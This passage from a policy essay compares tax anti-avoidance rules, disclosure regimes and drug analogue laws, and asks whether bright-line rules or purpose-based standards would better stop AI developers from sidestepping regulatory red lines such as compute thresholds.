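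The High Court of Australia rejected both by four votes to three in *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025). The majority found that the price of the concentrate covered only the concentrate, and that adding a royalty would have produced a fundamentally different deal. Unrelated companies had negotiated the contracts at arm's length, the price was not disproportionately high, and PepsiCo had used a similar model since the early 1900s. PepsiCo had therefore shown that there was no reasonable alternative, and without one there was no tax benefit. The minority saw a single bargain in which the price already included payment for the brands, and could easily imagine the American companies as the sellers, receiving that money themselves.

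Two judges in the court below had also ruled for PepsiCo, but would have found a tax-avoidance purpose if they had needed to decide the point. The High Court majority doubted that there was such a purpose. But the order of the tests means that a taxpayer can win whatever its purpose was if a court cannot say what else the taxpayer would have done. If an AI rule also required a comparison with what the developer would otherwise have done, a developer that had never planned a larger training run could benefit in the same way.

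The Australian Taxation Office said in March 2026 that it regards the PepsiCo facts as unique and will keep challenging similar arrangements, according to EY's *ATO releases Decision Impact Statement on High Court PepsiCo decision* (2026). It also wants courts to settle whether a taxpayer can win by showing just one reasonable alternative that carries no extra tax. If so, a company with several plausible alternatives can choose the most convenient. The Federal Court's appeal bench suggested that one is enough in a separate case, *Hicks*, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The tax office sought to appeal, but the High Court of Australia refused permission in April because the case raised no issue of principle (*Commissioner of Taxation v Ierna*, 2026), so the question remains open there.

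### When the American test is "relevant"

Section 7701(o) of the U.S. tax code applies only to transactions "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and it leaves judges to decide when the doctrine is relevant. The dispute in *Liberty Global* (2026) was about the word "relevant".

Liberty Global had noticed that two parts of the 2017 tax reform took effect on different dates. One gave American companies a deduction for certain foreign dividends, and the other taxed some of their foreign income. Through a series of internal transactions called "Project Soy", the company generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings in the gap between those dates and claimed the deduction. Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026) puts the refund at stake at $110 million.

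In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one against the company. According to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026), the majority held that the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code for a benefit Congress did not intend. The American rule has no express abuse test, but this reading of "relevant" comes close to adding one.

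Liberty Global asked the full court to rehear the case. In an opinion filed in August, the dissenting judge objected that the majority's test left too much to courts and the government (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, Tenth Circuit, 2026). American courts have disagreed about whether relevance is a separate question, and Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court* (2026) finds the decision in tension with a recent U.S. Tax Court ruling.

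### The deterrence sum

Suppose a company owes tax of C and can buy a scheme for R that would remove it. The authority defeats the scheme with probability p. If that happens, the company pays the original tax plus a penalty, F. A company interested only in the expected cost gains from the scheme when

R + p(C + F) < C.

If a company would owe 10 in tax, a scheme to avoid it costs 1 and there is no penalty, the company gains on average by trying the scheme unless the chance of defeat is at least 90%. If the scheme is defeated, the company pays the tax it would have owed anyway and loses only the 1 it spent on the scheme.

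The chance that a scheme is defeated is the chance that the authority finds it multiplied by the chance that the authority then wins. An authority that finds half of all schemes and wins 60% of its cases defeats 30% of schemes. If the tax is 10 and the scheme costs 1, the penalty would then have to exceed 20, or twice the tax, for the scheme to lose money on average. The table uses the same tax and scheme cost to repeat this calculation for the penalties described above.

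| Consequence of losing | Penalty on tax of 10 | Chance of defeat at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Tax restored, no penalty | 0 | 90% |
| Canada, 25% | 2.5 | 72% |
| US, 40% | 4 | 64% |
| UK, 60% | 6 | 56% |
| Australia, diverted profits tax at PepsiCo's ratio | About 70 | 11% |

The last row uses figures from *Landmark PepsiCo decision on Australian royalty withholding and diverted profits tax* (Leslie, 2025). The tax office claimed about $3.6 million in withholding tax or, alternatively, about $28.9 million in diverted profits tax, roughly eight times as much. A charge that large can deter a company even when the authority seldom wins. The other penalties are too low to do so when the company has a 30% chance of losing.

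The calculation leaves out interest, legal fees and damage to reputation, all of which make schemes less attractive, and it treats the chance of defeat as known. It also assumes that an authority can repair the harm by collecting money later. A tax authority usually can, but a dangerous AI model may have already done its harm by the time a court rules on it.

In Canada, a company that reports its scheme in advance escapes the 25% penalty, but the authority no longer has to find the scheme. If the authority would win 60% of the time, the company's expected cost is 7 with disclosure and 4.75 without it. The penalty alone therefore gives the company little reason to report, and Canada has separate penalties for failing to do so.

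### The rule-of-law objection

People should be able to work out what the law requires before they act. Critics argue that GAARs make tax depend on what a judge later decides about purposes that legislators may never have written down. PepsiCo's case supports them, because eleven judges across three courts split six to five on whether the diverted profits tax could apply to the contracts. PepsiCo's advisers could hardly have predicted the answer in 2009, eight years before that tax existed.

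Defenders reply that this uncertainty mostly affects people who deliberately test the limits of the law. Someone who buys a ready-made scheme with a circular flow of money has fair warning, even if nobody can say exactly where the limit is. This reply works better for Ramsay than for PepsiCo, whose contracts followed a business model about a century old.

Governments have also added procedural protections. In the UK, a court must consider the panel-approved guidance that was in force when the taxpayer acted, so HMRC cannot rely on stricter guidance issued later. Following a practice that HMRC accepted at the time also counts in the taxpayer's favour. Canada waives its penalty for anyone who reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an almost identical transaction.

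Advance clearance offers more certainty than either, because the authority commits before the taxpayer acts. Canadian and Australian taxpayers can ask for a ruling on whether the general rule will apply. The UK has no clearance procedure for its GAAR. Its panel gives an opinion only after a taxpayer has carried out the arrangement, although published opinions can guide other taxpayers.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is balanced. In the UK, HMRC must prove that a scheme is abusive and that HMRC's adjustments are fair, whereas in Australia the taxpayer must prove that the assessment is excessive. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Australian tax office thinks a taxpayer must do more than show that the office's alternatives are unreasonable. Putting the burden on the authority protects honest taxpayers but makes schemes harder to defeat. If putting the burden there cut the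 chance of defeating the scheme in the deterrence calculation from 60% to 45%, the penalty needed to deter that scheme would rise from half the tax to all of it.

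## Have anti-avoidance laws reduced tax avoidance?

Companies appear to pay somewhat more tax after their country adopts or strengthens a general anti-avoidance rule. The increase is largest among companies that avoided the most tax beforehand and in countries where taxpayers bear the burden of proof. HMRC also estimates that it loses much less tax to ready-made avoidance schemes than it did twenty years ago. The laws' contribution to these changes is less clear, because governments tend to pass several tax measures at once and nobody can observe avoidance directly.

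### Tax rates before and after a GAAR

Researchers usually measure avoidance by a company's effective tax rate, its reported tax expense divided by its pre-tax profit. A low rate can result from an avoidance scheme or from a relief that legislators intended, so it is a poor guide to whether any one company is avoiding tax. It is more useful for tracking changes across thousands of companies.

Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, used a method called stacked difference-in-differences, which compares each country that adopted a reform with countries that left their rules alone, then combines the results. Suppose effective tax rates rise from 25% to 28% in a country after a new GAAR, and from 26% to 27% in the comparison countries. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two percentage points. The method filters out events that affect every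 country, such as a global recession, but not another tax reform that the country adopted at the same time.

Researchers found a statistically significant fall in tax avoidance after anti-avoidance rules were introduced or strengthened. Avoidance fell among both domestic and multinational companies, and under both conventional general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) and rules based on economic substance.

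The sizes of these effects come from an early draft, Cowx and Kerr's *The general anti-avoidance rule* (2020), which used a simpler method. It covered 17 countries from 1998 to 2017 and 133,783 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year). Effective tax rates rose by about two to three percentage points after a country introduced a GAAR. The average rate in the sample was about 31%, so a company with a profit of 100 would have paid roughly 33 or 34 instead of 31. The table breaks down the draft's lowest estimate.

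| Group | Change in effective tax rate after a GAAR, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All companies | +2.1 |
| Companies with above-median avoidance beforehand | +7.5 |
| Other companies | −0.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Countries with weak tax enforcement beforehand | +4.2 |
| Other countries | +0.4 (not statistically significant) |
| Taxpayer bears some or all of the burden of proof | +5.0 |
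| Tax authority bears the burden of proof | −1.4 |

The result for heavy avoiders is consistent with a rule aimed at abusive schemes, but it probably overstates the rule's effect. The draft identified these companies by their low tax rates over the previous three years. Some had low rates because of a one-off event, and their rates would have risen again without any new law.

The burden-of-proof result relies on data from few countries. Japan supplies nearly three-quarters of the observations in the group where the authority bears the burden, and China supplies two-thirds of those where the taxpayer bears all of it. The comparison may therefore reflect other differences between the two countries. The estimated effect was also larger where the parties share the burden than where the taxpayer carries it alone, which is odd if the burden itself causes the effect. However, Cowx and Kerr report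 that leaving Japan out did not change their conclusions, and the published study again found the strongest effect where the burden lies with the taxpayer. The evidence favours putting the burden on taxpayers, but it does not show precisely how much difference this makes.

Other reforms introduced at the same time as a GAAR are a bigger problem. China introduced its GAAR in 2008 along with rules on foreign subsidiaries and company debt, and Greece adopted its GAAR and its foreign-subsidiary rules in 2014. When the draft accounted for such rules, the effect of the GAAR shrank only slightly. But when two rules start together in one country, a statistical model can separate their effects only by using data from other countries.

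The draft's revenue figures suggest that something besides general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) contributed to higher revenue. Across 18 countries, having a GAAR was associated with extra corporate tax revenue of about 0.65% of GDP, almost a fifth of these countries' average corporate tax revenue. A rise of two or three percentage points in a 31% tax rate would increase revenue by only 7% to 10%.

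Cowx and Kerr also tested whether GAARs make tax less predictable, as critics fear. Companies' effective tax rates varied less from year to year after a GAAR, although this result did not hold in some of their checks. A company's tax may be stable because it has given up lawful transactions that it was unsure about, so steadier rates do not refute the rule-of-law objection.

### China and Poland

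Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance in China*, followed 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010, covering the two years before the country's GAAR took effect and the three years after. Avoidance fell after the rule took effect. Companies with a Big Four auditor or with tax experts on their boards had avoided less tax than others before the reform, but this gap then narrowed. Leung and colleagues conclude that the GAAR partly replaced auditors and directors in restraining avoidance.

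The Chinese rule applied to every company from 1 January 2008, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. The law that contained the GAAR also consolidated China's corporate tax rules and cut the main rate from 33% to 25%, and the global financial crisis began within the year. Leung and colleagues credit the fall in avoidance to the strict new legislation and the consolidation together.

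Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the country's first general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) in 2004, and a second took effect in July 2016. *General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR) and the CIT Gap in Poland* (Pasternak-Malicka and Dębowski, 2025) examined whether the corporate tax gap, the difference between what companies should pay and what they do pay, was smaller in years when the tax authority used the rule more. One of its four tests, each based on seven or eight yearly figures, found a statistically significant relationship. In years with more GAAR proceedings, the gap was smaller as a share of GDP.

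This is weak evidence. Pasternak-Malicka and Dębowski had no direct estimate of the gap for 2021 onwards, so they assumed it was 30% of the tax companies should have paid. That makes the gap always three-sevenths of the tax collected, so it cannot show whether avoidance rose or fell. Three of the seven figures in the test that gave a significant result were calculated this way. The count of proceedings also included cases about personal income tax and other taxes.

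Poland's gap fell from 1.8% of GDP in 2015 to 1.0% in 2018, while the authority opened only six GAAR proceedings in 2017 and 2018. If the GAAR contributed to that fall, it did so mainly by deterring companies. But the government tightened several other tax rules in the same years, and the Polish figures don't separate their effects from the GAAR's.

*Tax Rules and Capital Reallocation* (Jamal, 2025) studies a targeted rule, the earnings stripping rule, which limits how much interest a company may deduct from its taxable profit. The rule applied to only some multinational groups, so Jamal could compare them with the rest. It reduced profit shifting and tax avoidance but also raised the cost of borrowing to invest. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is harder to study this way because in principle it applies to everyone.

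### How disclosure regimes work

A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) deters few people if the tax authority seldom discovers their schemes. Disclosure regimes require promoters or taxpayers to report certain schemes, whether or not they are lawful. The UK introduced its regime, Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS), in 2004.

Under DOTAS, the firm that designs or sells a scheme (the promoter) must normally report it, usually within five working days of making it available to clients. The client must report it instead if the promoter is abroad and has not done so, or is a lawyer whose duty of confidentiality prevents full disclosure. A company that designs a scheme for its own use must also report it.

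Under DOTAS, a scheme is reportable if a tax advantage is one of its main expected benefits and it fits at least one "hallmark", a description of the observable features of a type of arrangement. According to HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025), promoters should be able to recognise a hallmark while they are still developing a scheme or starting to sell it.

HMRC gives the scheme a reference number, which helps it find the scheme's users, and may publish the scheme's details. The government can then close the loophole for the future. HMRC can also make users pay the disputed tax before the dispute is settled. This removes one attraction of a weak scheme, the chance to keep the money for years until a court rules.

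In the United States, taxpayers must disclose "reportable transactions" on a form attached to their tax return. Advisers who earn more than a set amount from one must file a separate report by the end of the month after the quarter in which they became involved, and keep a list of clients that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can demand. Reportable transactions include those the IRS has already identified as avoidance and those with suspicious terms, such as a duty on the client to keep the adviser's strategy secret or a refund of fees if the tax benefit fails. An adviser cannot easily escape reporting by inventing a new scheme, because its terms of sale can make it reportable even if officials have never seen it.

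Public disclosure seems to achieve less. Since 2016 the UK has required large businesses to publish their tax strategy, in the hope that scrutiny would discourage avoidance. Xia (2024), in *Qualitative Disclosure as a Tax Enforcement Mechanism*, compared companies using a difference-in-differences design and found mostly no significant effect. A general statement of tax strategy gives officials and journalists no particular transaction to challenge, whereas a DOTAS report describes how a scheme works and who has used it.

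### Counting schemes and users

HMRC acknowledges that DOTAS disclosures have declined over time. Promoters may be inventing fewer schemes or reporting fewer of those they invent.

HMRC says that promoters redesign schemes to fall outside the hallmarks that make a scheme reportable, or rely on "tenuous arguments" that no hallmark applies. By the end of 2024, HMRC had used powers it gained in 2021 to force promoters to register 48 schemes. Most schemes now on sale are "disguised remuneration" schemes, which pay workers partly through loans or other supposedly untaxed sums. HMRC considers these reportable under an existing hallmark, but in 2025 it consulted on a new one that would cover them explicitly.

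A rise in the number of disclosed schemes is no easier to interpret. In *HMRC's failure* (2012), Tax Research UK cited such a rise as proof that HMRC was losing to avoiders, but it could have come from promoters obeying the disclosure law more often.

HMRC therefore also estimates how many people use schemes and how much tax they avoid. The table combines figures from several HMRC publications, which use different methods.

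| Tax year | Tax lost to all avoidance | Tax lost to marketed schemes | Individuals using schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | — | £1.5 billion | — |
| 2013–14 | — | — | 22,000 |
| 2017–18 | — | — | 41,000 |
| 2018–19 | — | £0.5 billion | 30,000 |
| 2019–20 | £1.5 billion | £0.5 billion | 28,000 |
| 2020–21 | £1.2 billion | £0.4 billion | 31,000 |
| 2022–23 | — | — | 36,000 |
| 2023–24 | £0.7 billion | £0.2 billion | — |

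The number of known users also depends on how hard HMRC looks for them. The peak of 41,000 came in the year when HMRC began using payroll data systematically to find schemes that promoters had hidden. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* attributes the jump mainly to this better detection. The number then fell, before rising from 28,000 to 36,000 in three years. A decline in disclosures therefore does not prove that fewer people are using schemes.

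### What HMRC's avoidance estimate includes

The amounts in the table suggest a large fall in avoidance, but the oldest and newest figures are not directly comparable. In March 2025 HMRC estimated the annual loss to marketed schemes at about £0.5 billion. Three months later, HMRC's *7. Tax gaps* (2025) put the loss for 2023–24 at £0.2 billion. In between, statisticians had changed the method and recalculated the series, but only back to 2015–16. TaxWatch (2025), a British research group, is therefore comparing estimates made in different ways when it describes a drop from £1.5 billion to about £200 million.

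Some yearly figures are also projections. In one earlier edition, HMRC estimated avoidance for 2022–23 by adjusting its 2019–20 estimate for growth in tax due. Such a projection cannot reflect a recent change in behaviour.

What HMRC counts as avoidance matters even more. Its total of £0.7 billion for 2023–24 includes £0.3 billion of corporation tax. HMRC puts disputes with taxpayers over how to read the law in a separate category, "legal interpretation", which made up 12% of the tax gap that year, or about £5.6 billion. Officials could put an aggressive arrangement by a large company in either category.

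Critics say the estimate leaves out much of what the public means by avoidance. Tax Research UK's *The UK tax gap is 90 billion a year* (2019) objects to the omission of corporate profit shifting, in which multinationals report profits in low-tax countries. Tax Research UK's earlier post, *I would love the UK to have reliable tax gap data* (2017), noted that HMRC had estimated avoidance of income tax, national insurance and capital gains tax at just £1 billion. By the government's own figures, people who set up companies to save tax were costing it at least £500 million a year in national insurance alone, and many other schemes were in use.

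This objection is partly about what a tax gap should measure. HMRC compares the tax it collects with the tax due under existing law, so avoidance that succeeds in reducing what a company legally owes does not add to the gap. Similarly, a regulator that counted only breaches of an AI red line would not count a developer who lawfully stopped just below a compute threshold.

The overall tax gap is a poor measure of avoidance. In June 2026 HMRC estimated the gap at 6.4% of all tax due in 2024–25, or £59.2 billion, compared with 7.5% in 2005–06. The gap also includes carelessness, error, evasion and unpaid bills, and avoidance was only 1% of it in 2023–24, so the total would hardly have moved even if avoidance had doubled or vanished.

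HMRC also makes large revisions to the total. Its *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) shows that the estimate for 2022–23 rose from 4.8% in the 2024 edition to 5.7% in 2025 and 6.6% in 2026. HMRC attributes such changes to newer data and better methods. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) points out that the revisions are almost always upwards and that, on the latest figures, the gap has grown overall since 2017–18. It also criticises HMRC for no longer publishing the loss from each type of behaviour as a share of tax due, which makes it harder to tell whether avoidance is becoming more common.

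### Where avoidance went

The British market for tax avoidance schemes has shrunk. The number of employers using them fell from about 6,000 in 2013–14 to 1,000 in 2019–20, according to the summary *HMRC report use of marketed tax avoidance schemes*. HMRC says that large businesses and reputable advisers have mostly left the market, and that small specialist firms, some of them offshore, now dominate it.

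Tax Journal's *Avoidance schemes on the rise* describes how promoters turned instead to middle earners such as contractors and agency staff, and reports that disguised remuneration made up 98% of the market by 2018–19. During the covid-19 pandemic, promoters targeted health workers returning to the National Health Service. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* found that about two-thirds of that year's users had used a scheme before.

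Penalties and bad publicity matter most to firms with a reputation and assets to protect, which may explain why those firms left the market first. The promoters who remain rarely belong to professional bodies or cooperate with HMRC. By the end of 2024 HMRC had named 129 promoters and issued more than £41 million in penalties to promoters who ignored orders to stop selling a scheme, yet some 20 to 30 organisations were still active. In HMRC's *Tackling promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (November 2025), the government set out a ban on promoting schemes with no realistic prospect of success and a power for HMRC to issue DOTAS penalties without going to court.

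For a tax authority, driving out all but about 20 promoters is a considerable success because the remaining loss is small. An AI ban with the same record might still fail, since a single developer could build the system the ban was meant to prevent.

TaxWatch warns that the new powers target a type of avoidance that may already be declining. Large companies may have replaced marketed schemes with arrangements designed by their own staff, or with profit shifting. HMRC's figures cannot show whether this has happened, because they exclude legally effective profit shifting.

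There is better evidence that strict rules move activity between countries. Cowx and Kerr, in *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, compared countries that adopted one of three kinds of rule with countries that had not yet done so. The rules were general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs), limits on interest deductions, and rules on the prices that companies in one group charge each other. After a country adopted one, growth in foreign investment there fell by 7.4 to 13.1 percentage points relative to the others. The decline remained when Cowx and Kerr excluded money that passed through a country only on paper.

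Cowx and Kerr also studied the wave of reforms that began in 2013 under an international project against profit shifting. Investment growth in lower-income countries then rose by about 5.8 points relative to richer ones, which suggests that companies redirected some of their investment. These figures measure investment rather than avoidance, so they do not show that avoidance schemes moved. A country that loses investment after tightening its tax rules can at least tax the activity that stays. But if an AI ban pushed a dangerous training run abroad, the country could lose the investment and still face the danger, because people can use a model from anywhere.

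## When does a bright line work better than a purpose-based standard?

Bright-line rules work best for conduct that is common and much the same each time, while purpose-based standards work better for rare or varied conduct and are harder to plan around. Most tax systems use both, with detailed rules for ordinary transactions and a general anti-avoidance rule to back them up. An AI red line could be a bright line, such as a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations, or a standard, such as a ban on building models that could help people make biological weapons.

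### Kaplow's comparison of costs

In the best-known analysis of this choice, *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes a rule from a standard by whether the law gets its content before or after people act. Drivers know in advance what a speed limit of 55 miles an hour allows, whereas a court decides afterwards whether someone broke a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed. In either case, somebody has to work out what speed is safe. Legislators do this once when they write a rule, but under a standard each careful driver and each court must do it again.

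Rules therefore cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. The table compares these costs for a common activity and a rare one, using invented figures.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | £2 million | £200,000 |
| Applying it to one case | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Total for a common activity (5,000 cases) | £7 million | £50.2 million |
| Total for a rare activity (20 cases) | £2.02 million | £400,000 |

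The rule costs £1.8 million more to write and saves £9,000 each time someone applies it, so it becomes cheaper after 200 cases.

The variety of cases matters as well as their frequency. If the 5,000 cases fall into 100 kinds that each need their own rule, each kind arises only 50 times, and writing all the rules costs £200 million, about four times the total cost of the standard.

Kaplow also considers what people know when they act. A driver can read a speed limit for free, but a company may have to pay a lawyer to predict how a court will apply a standard. If advice is expensive, some companies will guess, and a rule that fits individual cases less well may still produce better conduct overall. Precedent narrows the difference over time if similar cases keep coming to court, because companies learn more about what the standard requires from each decision.

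### Weisbach and the rare case

This arithmetic assumes a fixed mix of cases. In "Formalism in the Tax Law" (1999), the law professor David Weisbach pointed out that taxpayers choose their transactions. If a simple rule gets an unusual transaction wrong in the taxpayer's favour, advisers will find that transaction and sell it, and it will become common. Ramsay's pair of loans was one such transaction.

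Suppose the rule for the common activity gives the wrong answer in 1% of cases, and each mistake costs the public £20,000. Fifty mistakes add £1 million, and the rule is still much cheaper than the standard. But if avoiders rearrange their affairs until the rule gives the wrong answer in half of all cases, 2,500 mistakes add £50 million and bring the rule's total cost to £57 million, which is more than the standard costs.

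Legislators can patch the rule, but every patch makes it longer and may open another gap. Weisbach instead defended keeping the rule fairly simple and backing it with a standard. If officials apply that standard to only 100 suspicious cases, drafting and using it costs another £1.2 million, bringing the total to £8.2 million. This assumes that the standard corrects every mistake and that the threat of it deters most avoiders. In tax, such deterrence has depended heavily on detection and penalties.

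### Do detailed rules make the law certain?

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied how companies respond to tax and financial regulation, doubted that precise rules provide the certainty people expect. "The Elusive Spirit of the Law" (1991) describes a "formalist" style of regulation, which relies on clearly defined rules and literal interpretation. Picciotto explains in *Constructing Compliance* (2005) that formalism does not prevent avoidance, which McBarnet calls "creative compliance." Regulators respond with more detailed rules, and the code eventually becomes so complex that its effect is hard to predict.

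Picciotto adds that people can sincerely disagree about the meaning of even a basic rule. He asked colleagues what expenses an employee may deduct from taxable income, and their answers differed significantly, even among tax researchers. This was an informal exercise, but it suggests that a detailed text does not guarantee a shared understanding.

Complex rules also burden small companies proportionally more than large ones. Picciotto cites Australian figures for 1994–95, when businesses with a turnover below A$100,000 spent A$34.13 on tax compliance for every A$1,000 of turnover, while those with a turnover above A$10 million spent A$1.84. The largest taxpayers may even gain overall, because the tax planning they pay for can save them more than they spend on compliance. Frontier AI developers resemble the second group, so complicated rules would burden them little and give their lawyers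 more opportunities for avoidance.

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that rules are more certain than principles when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but that principles can be more certain when the conduct is complex and changing and the economic interests are large. His evidence included nursing homes, which he and Valerie Braithwaite had examined in "The Politics of Legalism" (1995). Australian inspectors, who applied 31 broad standards, agreed with one another more reliably than American inspectors, who had more than 500 detailed federal rules. The Americans could not check everything, so which breaches they recorded depended partly on which rules they happened to look for.

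The nursing home comparison shows that a long rulebook can produce inconsistent results. It is weaker evidence about avoidance, because nursing homes were not redesigning themselves to fall outside the legal definition. Agreement among inspectors is also different from a company's ability to predict how a court will rule.

In *Making tax law more certain*, Braithwaite proposes that legislators enact binding principles, including one against avoidance, and then write perhaps a dozen sets of rules for common transactions as examples of how the principles apply. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would override the rule, reversing their usual relationship. An AI law on this model might forbid building a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, and list training runs above a certain size as an example. A developer whose run fell just below that size would have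 no automatic defence.

Picciotto supports combining principles with rules, but thinks a principle against avoidance should not be the first or only principle. He wants each part of the law to state the idea of fairness behind it. Otherwise taxpayers know that the law forbids abuse but not what the provision is meant to achieve. The equivalent for an AI ban would be to state the danger it is meant to prevent.

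Kaplow's analysis contains a reply to these critics. He treats complexity as a separate question from whether the law gets its content before or after people act. A rule can be short, and a court applying a broad standard may have to weigh as many facts as the most elaborate rule would list. Comparing a long rule with a briefly worded standard can therefore hide the work that the standard leaves to judges. Australia's standard left them such work in PepsiCo's tax dispute. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) adds that complexity may be unavoidable, and can even reduce costs, where people find ways around simple commands.

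Both sides favour rules for stable, frequent conduct. They disagree most about complex fields where companies have a lot to gain from avoidance. In those fields, Braithwaite's design works only if judges and companies develop a common understanding of the principles. He acknowledged that judges might go back to treating the rules as binding.

### Bunching below a threshold

When companies try to avoid a bright line, the data often show bunching, a cluster of firms just below the threshold. Economists measure it by counting the firms at each size, fitting a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, and extending the curve through the sizes near it. The curve estimates how many firms there would have been at each size without the law.

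Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms in the band just below a threshold and 95 in the band just above, but the real numbers are 155 and 40. The 55 extra firms below match the 55 missing firms above, which suggests that about 55 firms stayed small because of the law. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the curve, and it becomes unreliable if another law starts at the same size.

Under French labour law, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a more expensive procedure for collective dismissals. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in "Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution", used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50 employees. They estimated that the rules cost a firm the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss to the economy at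 3.4% of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These totals depend on their model of the economy, but the drop at 50 is visible in the raw counts.

Some of that drop may be due to false reporting. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu later compared the headcounts firms declared for tax with payroll records, and attributed much of the bunching to firms under-reporting their size. A cluster below a threshold can therefore include evaders that lied about their size, avoiders that split or restructured the business, and firms that stopped hiring, and the number of firms in the cluster isn't enough to tell these groups apart.

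In France, a cost equal to 2.3% of the wage bill was enough to produce a visible cluster of firms just below the threshold, and a developer facing an AI ban would have far more at stake. But regulators could not detect avoidance by AI developers the same way, because the method requires data on thousands of firms and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Regulators would have to examine each training run that stopped just short of the limit.

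### Drug law as a test of both forms

Drug makers respond to prohibition much as AI developers might. They can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell a new substance with a similar effect. Governments have tried to stop this with both bright lines and purpose-based standards, so drug law lets us compare the two.

The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans drugs by name or by chemical family. The government banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010, and sellers quickly promoted naphyrone, often under the name NRG-1, as a legal replacement. The government banned naphyrone that July. It also wrote three successive definitions of synthetic cannabinoids, in 2009, 2013 and 2016, as chemists made compounds that fell outside each one. The EU's drugs agency recorded 101 new substances in 2014.

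The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 replaced this race with a standard for everything not already banned. It covers any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines because the definition would otherwise have covered them. The Act punishes production and supply with up to seven years in prison, but it punishes simple possession only inside prisons.

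The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reported that 332 shops had stopped selling the drugs within about six months and that police had made nearly 500 arrests. Its *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) concluded that the Act had largely ended sales in shops, but that street dealers had taken over part of the trade. The table gives official figures on use and deaths in England and Wales. Survey years run from April to March, and deaths are counted by the calendar year in which they were registered.

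| Measure | Before or during the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new psychoactive substance in the past year, ages 16–59 | 0.7% (2015–16) | 0.4% (2017–18) |
| Same, ages 16–24 | 2.6% (2015–16) | 1.2% (2017–18) |
| Deaths involving these substances | 123 (2016) | 61 (2017), 125 (2018) |

Use among young people fell sharply after the Act, although it had already been declining slightly. The survey covers private households, so it misses most prisoners and homeless people, the groups that synthetic cannabinoids harmed most. Deaths halved for a year, then returned to their earlier level. The Act greatly reduced casual use, but there is little sign that it produced a lasting fall in deaths.

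Prosecutors also had to argue about what the standard covered. In August 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed after defendants argued that it was an exempt medicine. Two months later the Court of Appeal rejected that argument for canisters sold for recreational use. In 2023 the government banned nitrous oxide by name under the older Act, a change that also made possession for recreational use an offence. The standard had covered substances nobody had yet identified, and ministers wanted a specific rule once one of them became common, as Kaplow's theory would predict.

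The United States chose a narrower standard in its analogue statute of 1986. A substance intended for human consumption counts as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug and, on most courts' reading, its effect is too. To avoid the statute, sellers labelled their products as bath salts or plant food and marked them "not for human consumption". Chemists can also disagree about similarity. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado threw out charges over AET after scientists, including a government chemist, gave conflicting views of its structure. Juries decide similarity as a question of fact, so prosecutors may have to prove it again for the same substance in the next case. Applying the standard therefore takes a lot of work each time, without producing the certainty that precedent normally brings.

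The US Drug Enforcement Administration drew a wide bright line for fentanyl in February 2018, when it banned a whole class of chemical relatives defined by specified changes to the fentanyl molecule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that law enforcement found about 90% fewer of these substances in the two years after the ban than in the two years before. But deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,500 in 2017 to 36,400 in 2019, mostly because of illegally made fentanyl itself. The ban removed much of the reward for inventing a legal variant, and suppliers willing to break the law sold the original drug.

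Drug law therefore provides some evidence that standards and broadly drawn classes protect against redesign. Both worked best on sellers who cared about staying legal. Frontier developers have offices, investors and large data centres, so they resemble the shops more than the street dealers.

### Applying the theory to frontier AI

Jonas Schuett and colleagues apply this debate to AI regulation in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They treat rules and principles as ends of a scale. For each legal requirement, they ask how specific it should be allowed to become and whether legislators, regulators, standards bodies or developers should fill in the detail. They work through nine safety practices, including model evaluations, the security of model weights and the reporting of vulnerabilities.

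"From Principles to Rules" recommends that legislators begin with high-level principles, that regulators closely supervise how developers follow them, and that governments urgently hire people who can do this supervision. It adds that requirements should probably become more specific later. The advice assumes, among other things, that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

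Kaplow's cost comparison also favors a standard here. If ten developers each start three major training runs a year, a law applies to 30 cases, well below the 200 at which the rule became cheaper in the earlier example. The techniques also change quickly, including methods that get more capability from less training compute. If legislators have to rewrite a rule every year, they incur the drafting cost every year, and the savings from 30 cases will never cover it.

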